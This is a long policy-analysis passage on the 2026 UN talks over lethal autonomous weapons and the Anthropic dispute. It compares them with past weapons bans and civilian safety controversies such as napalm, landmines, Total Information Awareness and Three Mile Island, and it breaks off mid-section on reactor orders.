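The expert group met from 2 to 6 March, in the first week of the war with Iran and just after the blacklisting of Anthropic. The timing was a coincidence, since the parties had set the dates the previous November, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Varella coordinates the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation that wants a treaty. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also uses the word "judgment". Judgment is a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can exercise judgment once, before launching a weapon, while control suggests that somebody can still direct or stop the weapon afterwards.

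Many delegations said the American phrase wouldn't protect civilians. Others argued that human control doesn't appear in existing humanitarian law, so the text shouldn't mention it. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards could deal with this century's problems, even if the wording was new. Pakistan's test seems right for a body whose job is to consider new rules, but it doesn't specify what "control" would require when a drone loses its radio link.

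### September: an agreed text with parts missing

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. The report includes an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons, which the parties had failed to reach for a decade, and provisions on reducing risk and holding people accountable. It also says that complying with humanitarian law requires control and human judgment. The United States thus accepted the word "control" after all, and three days later it told a meeting that these paragraphs reflected critical advances. But Italy noted that people could exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". A commander might meet that requirement by setting limits before launch, which is close to what the United States wanted in March.

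Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and some other countries had insisted on weakening provisions with wide support. The final version dropped several things:

- References to the design and development of weapons. Rules about these would have mattered most to companies that supply the technology, although the chair said that the text still covered various stages of a weapon's life.
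- International law other than humanitarian law. This leaves out human rights law, which would be important if police or border guards used the same machines.
- Ethical considerations, which are the basis of the argument that a machine shouldn't kill people even if it follows the law of war.
- References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text does require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, which preserves part of the idea.

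Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed some of these changes at the last minute. It still accepted the report, because it wanted the text to become the basis for negotiations.

### What each side wanted next

Delegations explained their positions on 8 September while preparing for the November conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of the session.

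Russia said it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions, because humanitarian law already applied in full. It also thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It agreed that humans must keep control, but wanted each state to decide how. It also wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

The United States was less blunt, saying the group "simply needs more time to make more progress". It suggested specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how countries follow the law. It didn't reject an instrument, but said work on one would require more detailed legal and technical discussion. By November it favoured voluntary norms over immediate prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

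Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Austria told the September meeting that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", and warned that countries would otherwise each interpret the law their own way. Panama said if the group was only going to repeat itself, it should meet for no more than five days. India wanted deliberations to continue and warned against stigmatising new technology, while China asked only for a mandate everyone could accept.

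Russia has a point that a weapon doesn't become lawful just because no treaty mentions it. But its proposal illustrates Austria's worry, because if every government decides for itself what human control means, all of them can promise it without changing any weapon.

The ICRC and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had jointly asked in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported that in August they warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" by letting machines target people by themselves. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations, insisted on negotiations and said they could be finished in one year.

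### November: "elaborate" in place of "negotiate"

The review conference opened on 16 November and ran into the early hours of 21 November. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (2026) that Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak (*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The conference never formally adopted its agenda, and delegates talked informally all week.

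Governments eventually agreed that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some countries, which he didn't name, had objected to the word "negotiate". Rauf said the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was dropped at Russia's insistence.

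| Decision | Task for the expert group | Period |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | 2022 |
| November 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | 2024–2026 |
| November 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | 2027–2028 |

The decision used the same verb as in 2021, but it was some progress because an instrument is a more definite goal than "possible measures". The Swiss government called the decision a "significant step forward".

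A mandate to "negotiate" a protocol would have committed the parties to work on a binding text. With that word gone, they will decide only after drafting the instrument whether it will be a protocol or a non-binding framework, so a government can take part for two years without accepting that there should be a treaty. Even a mandate to negotiate wouldn't have guaranteed a treaty, because any party could still have blocked the result.

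The other deleted phrase was "prohibitions and restrictions". A text that banned nothing would have fallen short of a mandate containing that phrase, but without it, Russia could argue that a list of good practices is enough. Thöni still expected the talks to work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate, but that was his interpretation of the mandate, which doesn't require it.

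Supporters of a treaty have a way around the veto. According to Stop Killer Robots, Article 8 of the convention allows a state to propose a protocol in writing, and if at least 65 parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all countries. By September, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, so in theory there was enough support.

But South Africa, which favoured a clear negotiating mandate, warned against moving the issue to other forums, because the convention brings together countries with different military interests, including Russia and the United States. A treaty that the main developers ignore would do little to restrain their weapons directly, though it might make such weapons less acceptable elsewhere. Rauf thought the most committed governments were increasingly prepared to negotiate outside the CCW if it stayed blocked, as others had done to ban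 cluster munitions. He expected their choice to depend on the next two years.

### Whether the company disputes changed any government's position

Campaigners cited the dispute over Anthropic. Varella wrote in March that it showed the need for binding international rules, and linked Washington's hostility to company limits to its rejection of "human control". In June a civil society coalition named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in a statement that also mentioned the dispute, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026).

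The campaigners' main demand, a negotiating mandate, came before the blacklisting. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had asked for one on 28 January, a month earlier. By August, Stop Killer Robots was telling governments in a briefing that "public alarm is growing", but the briefing cited reports of harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza and didn't name any AI company.

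The war may have led campaigners to ask for broader restrictions. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) joined Stop Killer Robots in asking governments to stop basing targeting decisions on any kind of AI, including generative models, until there were rules for it. Such a pause could affect Maven, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. The Geneva talks don't deal with domestic surveillance, so even a strong treaty would restore only one of Anthropic's two limits.

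Evidence that governments reacted to the dispute is much harder to find. Austria, China, France, India, Russia, South Africa and the United States all spoke at the September meeting, and none mentioned an AI company.

The American position had also hardened before the dispute. In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had supported the year before. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quoted the US objection to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralised control". The administration's dislike of outside limits on military AI probably led to both its treatment of Anthropic and its position in Geneva, so one didn't need to cause the other.

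Support for negotiations grew quickly in 2026. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the campaign's monitoring project, Automated Decision Research, traces the count of supporting states to a joint statement that Brazil delivered in September 2025.

| Date | Countries | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiating on the basis of the rolling text | Automated Decision Research |
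| 2 March 2026 | Over 40 | The same | Varella |
| 6 March 2026 | Over 70 | The same | Varella |
| August 2026 | 130 | A binding instrument in principle | Stop Killer Robots |
| September 2026 | 76 | Moving to negotiations | Human Rights Watch |
| November 2026 | 98 | Negotiating a binding instrument, or being open to it | JURIST |

The jump in March is the best evidence that something changed that week, but a group of African states accounted for part of it, and governments seldom agree on a joint position within a few days of a news story. The March session was also the expert group's first since the original statement. The rise to 98 in November is partly due to a looser definition that includes countries merely open to negotiating.

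The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Every UN member can vote in the Assembly and none has a veto, but its resolutions aren't binding. The United Nations recorded 164 votes in favour in 2023. The campaign Stop Killer Robots reported 161 in 2024 (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*), 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) and 163 in October 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

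The total was seven votes higher than in 2025 but one lower than in 2023. Attendance alone can produce a difference of that size, so the increase was not necessarily a response to the year's events. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024) explains that the 2024 total rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the full Assembly because five more countries recorded votes. The resolution's wording also changes from year to year. The 2023 version asked for a report, while the 2025 version referred to "future negotiation", so supporting it meant agreeing to more.

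A vote records a government's official position but not the reasons for it, and ministries rarely publish their instructions to diplomats. Public anger could have persuaded a foreign minister who never mentioned Anthropic in a speech. A consensus text is an even worse measure of public pressure, because it reflects what the most reluctant country will accept. Even if voters had persuaded thirty more governments to demand a treaty, Russia could still have insisted on the same deletions.

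## Past military scandals and the bans that did or did not follow

Governments have banned weapons before, as supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons point out, but the strongest armies could often do without those weapons or kept exceptions for the uses they cared about. Six cases from the Vietnam War to 2003 give some idea of how much public anger contributed to bans.

| Technology | What people learned | Who mobilised | What they demanded | What law followed | Military value at the time |
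|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A nerve gas test killed about 6,000 sheep in Utah in 1968 | Journalists, scientists and a congressman | Disclosure and limits on chemical and biological weapons | US renunciation in 1969, treaty in 1972 | Low, according to a White House review |
| Weather modification | US aircraft had secretly seeded clouds over Southeast Asia | Reporters and a few senators | A treaty against weather warfare | Treaty in 1977, with a high threshold | Low |
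| Landmines | Mines went on maiming people long after wars ended | Over 1,000 organisations and some governments | A total ban | Treaty in 1997, without the US, Russia or China | Disputed |
| Napalm | It was burning Vietnamese civilians, and Dow Chemical made it | Students and clergy | That Dow stop making it | Limited protocol in 1980 | High |
| Total Information Awareness | The Pentagon planned to search Americans' records for terrorists | Civil liberties groups and senators from both parties | An end to the programme | Congress cut off funding in 2003, with exceptions | High for foreign intelligence |
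| Blinding lasers | Armies were developing lasers that could blind soldiers (no scandal) | Sweden, Switzerland and the Red Cross | A ban before armies used them widely | Protocol in 1995 | Low for blinding people, high for other lasers |

Congress took less than a year to act on Total Information Awareness, but the treaties took between four and fourteen years from the first scandal or organised campaign. The lack of a law ten months after Anthropic's blacklisting therefore isn't unusual.

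### Dead sheep and biological weapons

In March 1968 a jet on a test flight over Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, released some of the nerve agent VX higher than planned. About 6,000 sheep died on nearby ranches. Most people blamed the army, but the public had to wait until 1998 to see an official admission that nerve agent had killed the sheep.

The wider programme got more attention the following February, when NBC broadcast a report on chemical weapons. Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from Buffalo, saw it. According to a chronology by CBW Events, a project on the history of chemical and biological warfare, he later said the report showed how little Congress had known. President Nixon ordered a review of American policy, and on 25 November 1969 he renounced biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

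The ban came soon after the public outrage over the sheep, but it covered a different weapon. VX is a chemical weapon, and Nixon kept the chemical arsenal so that the United States could retaliate with it. A treaty banning chemical weapons didn't open for signature until 1993. If anger about the sheep had decided the outcome, nerve gas would probably have been banned first.

Military value explains the difference better. The review took six months, involved every relevant agency and concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling advantage. They were unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, offers some evidence to the contrary. It reports that the programme had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" when Nixon ended it, and that the army had stockpiled anthrax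 and several other agents. But a weapon that performs well in trials can still be of little use to a nuclear power, especially if poorer enemies could copy it cheaply. The scandal probably helped bring about the review without determining its conclusion.

The convention also had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme.

### Rainmaking over Vietnam

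From 1966 to 1972, American aircrews tried to lengthen the monsoon over parts of Southeast Asia in a secret project called Operation Popeye. They flew into storms and burned canisters of silver or lead iodide, whose particles give water something to condense on. They hoped the extra rain would wash out enemy supply routes. Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* put the cost at about $3.6 million a year.

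Reporters exposed parts of Operation Popeye while the Nixon administration was still denying it, and the Senate passed a resolution urging a treaty against weather warfare. In March 1974 officers finally briefed Senator Claiborne Pell in secret. They told him the operation's success had been "certainly limited" and couldn't be verified. The details became public two months later.

A secret Pentagon study from that year, which the U.S. State Department published as *Paper Prepared in the Department of Defense*, called the state of the art "minimal" even for fog and rain, the most advanced areas of weather modification. It found no militarily useful way to control the oceans or the upper atmosphere.

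Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, gave President Ford the options for limiting weather warfare in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban rainmaking as a weapon. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to ban only techniques with "long-lasting, widespread, or severe effects", which would still allow the military to make rain or fog over a battlefield. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no limits, but Kissinger had told Nixon that they could accept the narrower ban because it would do "no serious damage" to the military's position.

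Kissinger thought the military case for rainmaking was not very strong. He still recommended the Pentagon's version for the first talks with the Soviet Union, partly because small-scale rainmaking might be impossible to detect. He warned Ford that critics would accuse the United States of banning everything "except the things we know how to do and have done".

The Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in 1977. It prohibits hostile techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", which is the Pentagon's 1974 formula with two words swapped. An American delegate in Geneva defended the threshold as a way to avoid arguing over "essentially trivial issues", according to the US State Department's *Telegram 1662 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Environmental Modification Convention* records that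 the US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0.

The treaty might not have stopped Popeye. The negotiators understood "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season, so successfully extending the monsoon across a region might have broken the rule, but seeding the clouds above one road for an afternoon probably wouldn't have.

The scandal seems to have put weather warfare on the diplomatic agenda. Without it, two superpowers had little reason to spend years negotiating over a technique that barely worked. But the Pentagon largely decided what the ban would cover. Similarly, in 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee took the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from a Pentagon directive.

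### Landmines and the Ottawa Process

The landmine ban is harder to dismiss because many armies wanted to keep the weapon. Soldiers had long considered mines efficient and even indispensable, according to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020), in which two German political scientists compare three weapons campaigns.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which began in 1992, published photographs of people who had lost limbs, data from field hospitals and estimates of what mines cost farmers and health services. Rosert and Sauer note that the campaign presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary". It also challenged the military argument for mines with studies that found they had little effect on who won a war. Fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, told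 President Clinton that antipersonnel mines were not essential.

Campaigners for a ban on antipersonnel mines first tried the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but its 1995–96 review conference produced only restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the UN, in what became known as the Ottawa Process. Governments that supported a ban had full voting rights and could decide by a two-thirds majority, while the others could only observe. After 14 months the negotiators had a treaty against using, making, stockpiling or transferring the mines, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2000).

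Russia, China and India stayed away. The United States asked for five changes that the Institute for Policy Studies says would have weakened the treaty. The other governments rejected them, and the United States never joined. Leaving out the reluctant countries made a strong treaty possible, but it didn't bind them.

Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Only 25 governments backed a declaration on them at the CCW's 2006 review conference. Two years later the Oslo Process produced a convention that bans them completely, again without the United States, Russia or China.

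In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. The treaty bars Ukraine from leaving while it is at war, so Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations instead.

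These withdrawals are a good test of the military-value explanation. The humanitarian argument was just as strong in 2025 as in 1997, since mines still injured people in the same ways. But the five governments now thought a Russian invasion was much more likely and mines therefore more useful. More than 150 countries stayed in the treaty, though most don't share a border with a likely invader.

### The companies that made parts for mines

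The landmine campaign also tested whether shaming suppliers works. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) identified 47 American companies that had helped make antipersonnel mines, more than twice as many as the Pentagon had acknowledged.

Few of the companies on the list thought of themselves as arms makers. The Pentagon usually hired one large contractor, which bought parts from many others, and some of those parts were ordinary electronic components that could also be used in a pager or a refrigerator. Several suppliers objected to being listed. Companies that sell general-purpose AI models could object for the same reason.

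Human Rights Watch asked all 47 companies to renounce any future part in making mines. Seventeen agreed, 17 refused and 13 sent no written reply. Motorola was the first to agree, in the summer of 1996. It promised to do everything "reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts for mines, and sent its subsidiaries a 40-page guideline on how to comply.

These companies gave up little revenue by making the promise. Multinational Monitor reported that American stockpiles were full and that the Pentagon had no plans to buy more mines until at least 2004. Human Rights Watch found no company for which mines were a significant source of income. Alliant Techsystems, the firm with the largest contracts, refused to make the promise. It had won about $336 million in contracts for antipersonnel and antitank mines in a decade. General Electric said it knew of no active contracts, but its statement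 did not cover future work.

By April 2000 the number of companies that had renounced antipersonnel mines had risen only from 17 to 19, according to Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*. The United States had made none since 1996, but it hadn't banned or suspended production either. Its warehouses were full, which explains the pause at least as well as stigma does. The companies' pledges gave campaigners good publicity but didn't bring the United States into the mine ban treaty.

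### Napalm and the protests against Dow

The closest historical match for OpenAI in 2026 is Dow Chemical, a consumer brand that became the public face of an unpopular war because of one contract. In 1965 the air force adopted a new formula for napalm, a sticky incendiary jelly. The formula contained polystyrene, which Dow made, so the government asked Dow to bid, and it became the only supplier. Within about a year protesters were picketing Dow's plants and boycotting its other products, and at Harvard 250 students barricaded a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours, according to Time's *Students*.

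Dow's president, H. D. Doan, answered the protesters in 1967 in *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow*. He wrote that napalm had brought in about $5 million the year before, less than half of one per cent of sales, and that the company could detect no effect on sales from the protests. The number of recruiting interviews had gone up. But he worried that people were starting to think of Dow as the napalm company, although it made more than 800 products, and that it might be losing good scientists without knowing it.

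Doan's main argument would have suited the Pentagon in 2026. He wrote that the American government was still representative and responsive to the people, so a company should supply what the country's soldiers needed. He said Dow would stop only if despotic leaders took over. Protesters compared this to the German industrialists who said at Nuremberg that they had only followed orders. Doan replied that the United States wasn't Nazi Germany. That is true, but a democratic government can still use a weapon in ways its voters would reject if they saw them.

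Dow stopped making napalm in 1969. Time's *Corporations* reported that its contract had expired in May and that students at Notre Dame, unaware of this, locked up a Dow recruiter months later. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)* dates the loss of the contract to June and says it is unclear whether the protests were the reason. Another manufacturer took over, and American forces kept dropping napalm, much as Palantir later took over Project Maven from Google.

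Protocol III of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, forbids attacking civilians with incendiary weapons and dropping such weapons from the air on military targets among concentrations of civilians. In *An Overdue Review* (2017), Human Rights Watch says that public outrage over napalm and the firebombing of Dresden and Tokyo gave governments a reason to act, but that Cold War politics limited the result.

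The ban on incendiary weapons has large gaps. Armies may still burn enemy soldiers, and they may fire incendiary weapons from the ground at a target in a populated area if it is "clearly separated" from the civilians and they take precautions. The United States joined only in 2009, and it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons among civilians when it judges that they would do less harm than the alternatives. A roundtable report by Norwegian People's Aid (2024) lists this reservation among the controversies.

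In 1980 many governments saw the protocol as a first step, and Human Rights Watch's *Strengthening Humanitarian Protections* (2011) recounts that several wanted to improve it at the convention's review conferences. The first conference, held 15 years later, concentrated on mines, and the next two on still other weapons. Legislators who accept a weak rule on autonomous weapons in the hope of strengthening it later could have the same experience.

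### Why napalm got a protocol and cluster bombs didn't

*Salience and the emergence of international norms* (Rosert, 2018) compares napalm with cluster munitions. Both weapons inflicted terrible injuries on civilians, American forces used both heavily in the same war, and diplomats discussed both at the same conference, yet only napalm got a protocol in 1980. Rosert attributes this largely to salience, the amount of attention an issue receives. Napalm had been famous for years, while few people had heard of cluster munitions.

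Media attention can make organisations more likely to take up a problem, and can make it easier to recruit supporters and embarrass governments. Rosert acknowledges that campaigns also create attention. But the comparison rules out some rival explanations, because the weapons were similarly cruel and militarily useful, and the negotiating forum was similar.

Rosert also rejects the idea that states regulate only weapons they consider obsolete. The United States used napalm on a huge scale in Vietnam, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs called it a military necessity, and opponents of a ban brought studies to the negotiations showing how well incendiary weapons worked. Rosert is right that governments can agree to limit a useful weapon. But the protocol they agreed on left most military uses legal, so the weapon's usefulness may have determined how far the law went.

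From 1968, activists in Minneapolis campaigned for years against Honeywell, a local company that most Americans knew for its thermostats but that also made cluster bombs. Like the students who protested against Dow, they had a company to blame, but that wasn't enough to make the weapon famous, and no treaty banned cluster munitions until 2008.

### Total Information Awareness

The nearest precedent for Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance is a research programme called Total Information Awareness. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set it up in 2002 to develop software that would search enormous collections of records for signs of terrorist plots. Those records could have included Americans' travel, purchases and communications. John Poindexter, who ran the programme, had been convicted of lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, but a court had overturned the convictions.

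In November 2002 newspapers drew attention to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme run by John Poindexter. The American Civil Liberties Union and conservative groups such as Eagle Forum opposed it. In February 2003 Congress demanded a report and barred the Pentagon from deploying the system against Americans without congressional permission. The Pentagon renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness in May. That July senators publicised another of Poindexter's projects, a market in which traders could have bet on events such as terrorist attacks, and he resigned soon afterwards. Congress cut off funding for Terrorism Information Awareness in September.

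No other case here produced a law so quickly. Congress needed no other country's agreement, it could act through a spending bill that had to pass anyway, and the opposition came from both parties. The second scandal also helped, so concern about privacy explains only part of the speed.

But the same law allowed work on some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence, with details in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that important parts of the programme had moved to a research office at the NSA's headquarters under new names. Throughout this time, a separate NSA programme had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and the public learned its full extent only in 2013.

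Congress abolished a programme and its office without prohibiting the practice people objected to. This was partly deliberate, since many members wanted the tools for use against foreigners. A law that limits what the Pentagon may do with Americans' data, whatever the software is called, would be harder to get around in this way. Senator Gillibrand's bill takes that approach.

### A ban without a scandal

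Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, although there was no company to boycott and no large group of victims. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991, the Red Cross held four meetings of experts on the technology, the injuries and the law, and used the findings to persuade governments privately. Human Rights Watch later added some public pressure. The United States at first opposed the ban but became one of its main supporters.

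Low military value is again a plausible reason for the ban on blinding lasers. Rosert and Sauer report that armed forces in roughly thirty countries were interested in lasers, but mostly for measuring distances, guiding munitions and disabling the optical sensors on tanks. Being able to permanently blind soldiers added little military value beyond these uses.

France and Germany wanted the ban on blinding laser weapons to prohibit blinding as a method of war. The final wording prohibits only weapons designed to blind people permanently, as the United States and Britain wanted. An army can therefore use a laser against a tank's sights even if the beam might injure the gunner's eyes.

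A ban can therefore happen without public anger at a company, and the protests against Dow and Honeywell suggest that such anger isn't enough to produce one. A scandal might still speed up a ban, since the laser ban took nine years.

### What a list of successful bans leaves out

Campaigners tend to cite the bans on landmines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions. All three had determined campaigners, so studying only these successes could lead someone to overestimate how often such campaigns win. Estimating their success rate requires counting the failures too, but people rarely write histories of campaigns that produced no treaty.

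In negotiations that began in 1978, governments proposed restrictions on seven kinds of weapon because they considered them especially inhumane, according to Rosert. The resulting convention covered three. It restricted mines and incendiary weapons, and it fully prohibited only weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, which armies hardly used and which were probably the least useful on the list. Flechettes (small metal darts) and fuel-air explosives got no protocol, and few people today remember the attempt to restrict them.

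Governments were at least willing to propose rules for those seven weapons, while other problems never get that far. The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied why some issues attract worldwide campaigns and others don't, and she discusses the killer robots campaign in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. According to Rosert and Sauer's summary of her research, she found that a few established organisations act as gatekeepers. Negotiations followed when Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross took up small arms, but none took place on depleted uranium ammunition, which they neglected. Autonomous weapons got past the gatekeepers in 2012, when Human Rights Watch published a full report on them.

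Low military value is a convincing explanation for a ban only if the weapon was poorly regarded beforehand, as biological weapons and rainmaking were, because any successfully banned weapon can seem in hindsight to have been worth little. The explanation works less well for landmines, which the Pentagon defended throughout, or for napalm. Across the six cases, military value is a poor guide to whether governments will pass any law, but a fairly good guide to which exceptions they will insist on and which countries will refuse to join.

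### How closely these cases resemble AI

Rosert and Sauer think the campaign against autonomous weapons has copied earlier ones too closely. Landmines and blinding lasers are objects an inspector can recognise, but autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off. So a drone that chooses its own targets may look identical to one a person steers.

Military AI also causes no characteristic injury. A missing leg suggested a landmine, and people could easily imagine being blinded by a laser. Someone killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as someone killed by a piloted one. The strike on the school in Minab produced the kind of victims who have moved governments to act in the past, but AI's part in it is still unclear.

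The usual legal argument, that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate, might not last either. Mines are indiscriminate because they can't tell a soldier from a child, but autonomous weapons may get better at it. Rosert and Sauer therefore advise campaigners to rely more on the argument that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, which would still apply if the software improved. They also recommend a legal duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. That would avoid having to define the category, but governments would have to agree on what counts as control, which they have struggled to do in Geneva.

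One objection in 2020 to negotiating a ban outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was that only 30 countries supported one. That objection is weaker now, since 98 countries were at least open to negotiating a binding instrument by November 2026. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left the CCW after a single failed review conference. The campaign against autonomous weapons has stayed through three. An Ottawa-style treaty now looks feasible, but the same countries as before would probably not join.

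The largest difference between the older cases and AI is military value. In 1974 the Pentagon could give up most weather warfare because it didn't work. In 2026 it was rapidly expanding Maven and its plans for autonomous warfare. If the older cases are a guide, any limits it accepts on autonomous weapons will have broad exceptions. Nuclear launch decisions are more like biological weapons, because few officers want software to make those decisions. The Senate committee wrote its firmest prohibition on that use.

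For surveillance, Total Information Awareness is a more encouraging precedent than any of the weapons, because Congress can again act alone and has support from voters in both parties. But in 2003 Congress acted against a programme still in development. Commercial AI models can already search and summarise personal data, and the agencies that a ban would restrict are already using them.

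## Past civilian controversies over broken assurances

Civilian technologies are easier to restrict than weapons in one respect, because no army has to give them up. American regulators told the public that nuclear reactors were extremely safe, British ministers said the same about beef, and companies sold facial recognition to the police as a reliable tool. Later events made these assurances hard to believe. New rules followed, though some of the best-known changes that people blame on the scandals had already begun before them.

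### What Americans heard about reactors

In October 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses reactors, published the Reactor Safety Study. In its press release, the NRC put the yearly chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion. The agency's chairman called the study "soundly based and impressive".

A review undermined this assurance before the reactor failed. Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its summary, so the NRC asked Harold Lewis, a professor in California, to lead the review. His group praised the general method, but concluded in September 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its accident probabilities. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Lewis told the agency that the summary didn't really summarize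 the study and was meant to tell the public that reactors were safe.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. The documents come from Lewis (1979), an agency lawyer with the same surname as the professor, and include an internal survey that found only three pieces of the agency's work needed reconsidering as a result. This suggests the study had been used more to reassure people than to regulate reactors. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme broadcast a few days later, said the withdrawal had given opponents of nuclear energy "a psychological boost".

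Ten weeks after the withdrawal, on 28 March, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor, as it should have, but then stuck open while control room instruments showed it as closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. The operators thought the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

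The two million people in the area received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Investigators found no detectable effects on anyone's health. The accident therefore didn't contradict the estimate of one death in five billion, but it showed that a plant could fail in a way its operators didn't understand. People who had just heard the agency disown its risk figures had little reason to accept new ones.

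### A smaller change in opinion than people remember

Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than forty polls from the nine months after the accident. Before the accident, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 points in the Harris poll. The lead fell to 1 point just afterwards and recovered to 19 by August. It disappeared in the autumn, after a presidential commission reported on the accident, but was back to 12 points in January 1980. That was 14 points lower than before the accident, which means that a net 7 people in every 100 had moved from support to opposition.

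Opinion had also started to shift before the accident. In October 1978, Harris found that 56% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% would accept one, a sharp reversal of earlier results. Another pollster repeated the question shortly after the accident and got nearly the same answers.

As with the 2026 polls on military AI, the results depended heavily on the wording. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new nuclear plants until the safety questions were answered, but only 21% to 26% objected to more licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. In a poll that HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites, 23% wanted to close all the plants and 60% didn't.

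Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* argues that support for new plants took three years to drop because Americans were worried about energy in 1979 and had stopped worrying by 1982. Bisconti works for the nuclear industry, and the Harris figures instead show an immediate fall. But Bisconti's explanation fits the partial recovery quite well. People seem to have tolerated a technology they distrusted as long as they thought they needed the electricity.

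### Reactor orders fell first

According to a common story, Three Mile Island ended nuclear plant construction in the United States. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists how many reactors utilities ordered and cancelled each year.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
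| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |

Reactor orders fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975, four years before the accident. By the end of 1978, utilities had cancelled 53 reactors, 43% of the 124 they would eventually cancel.

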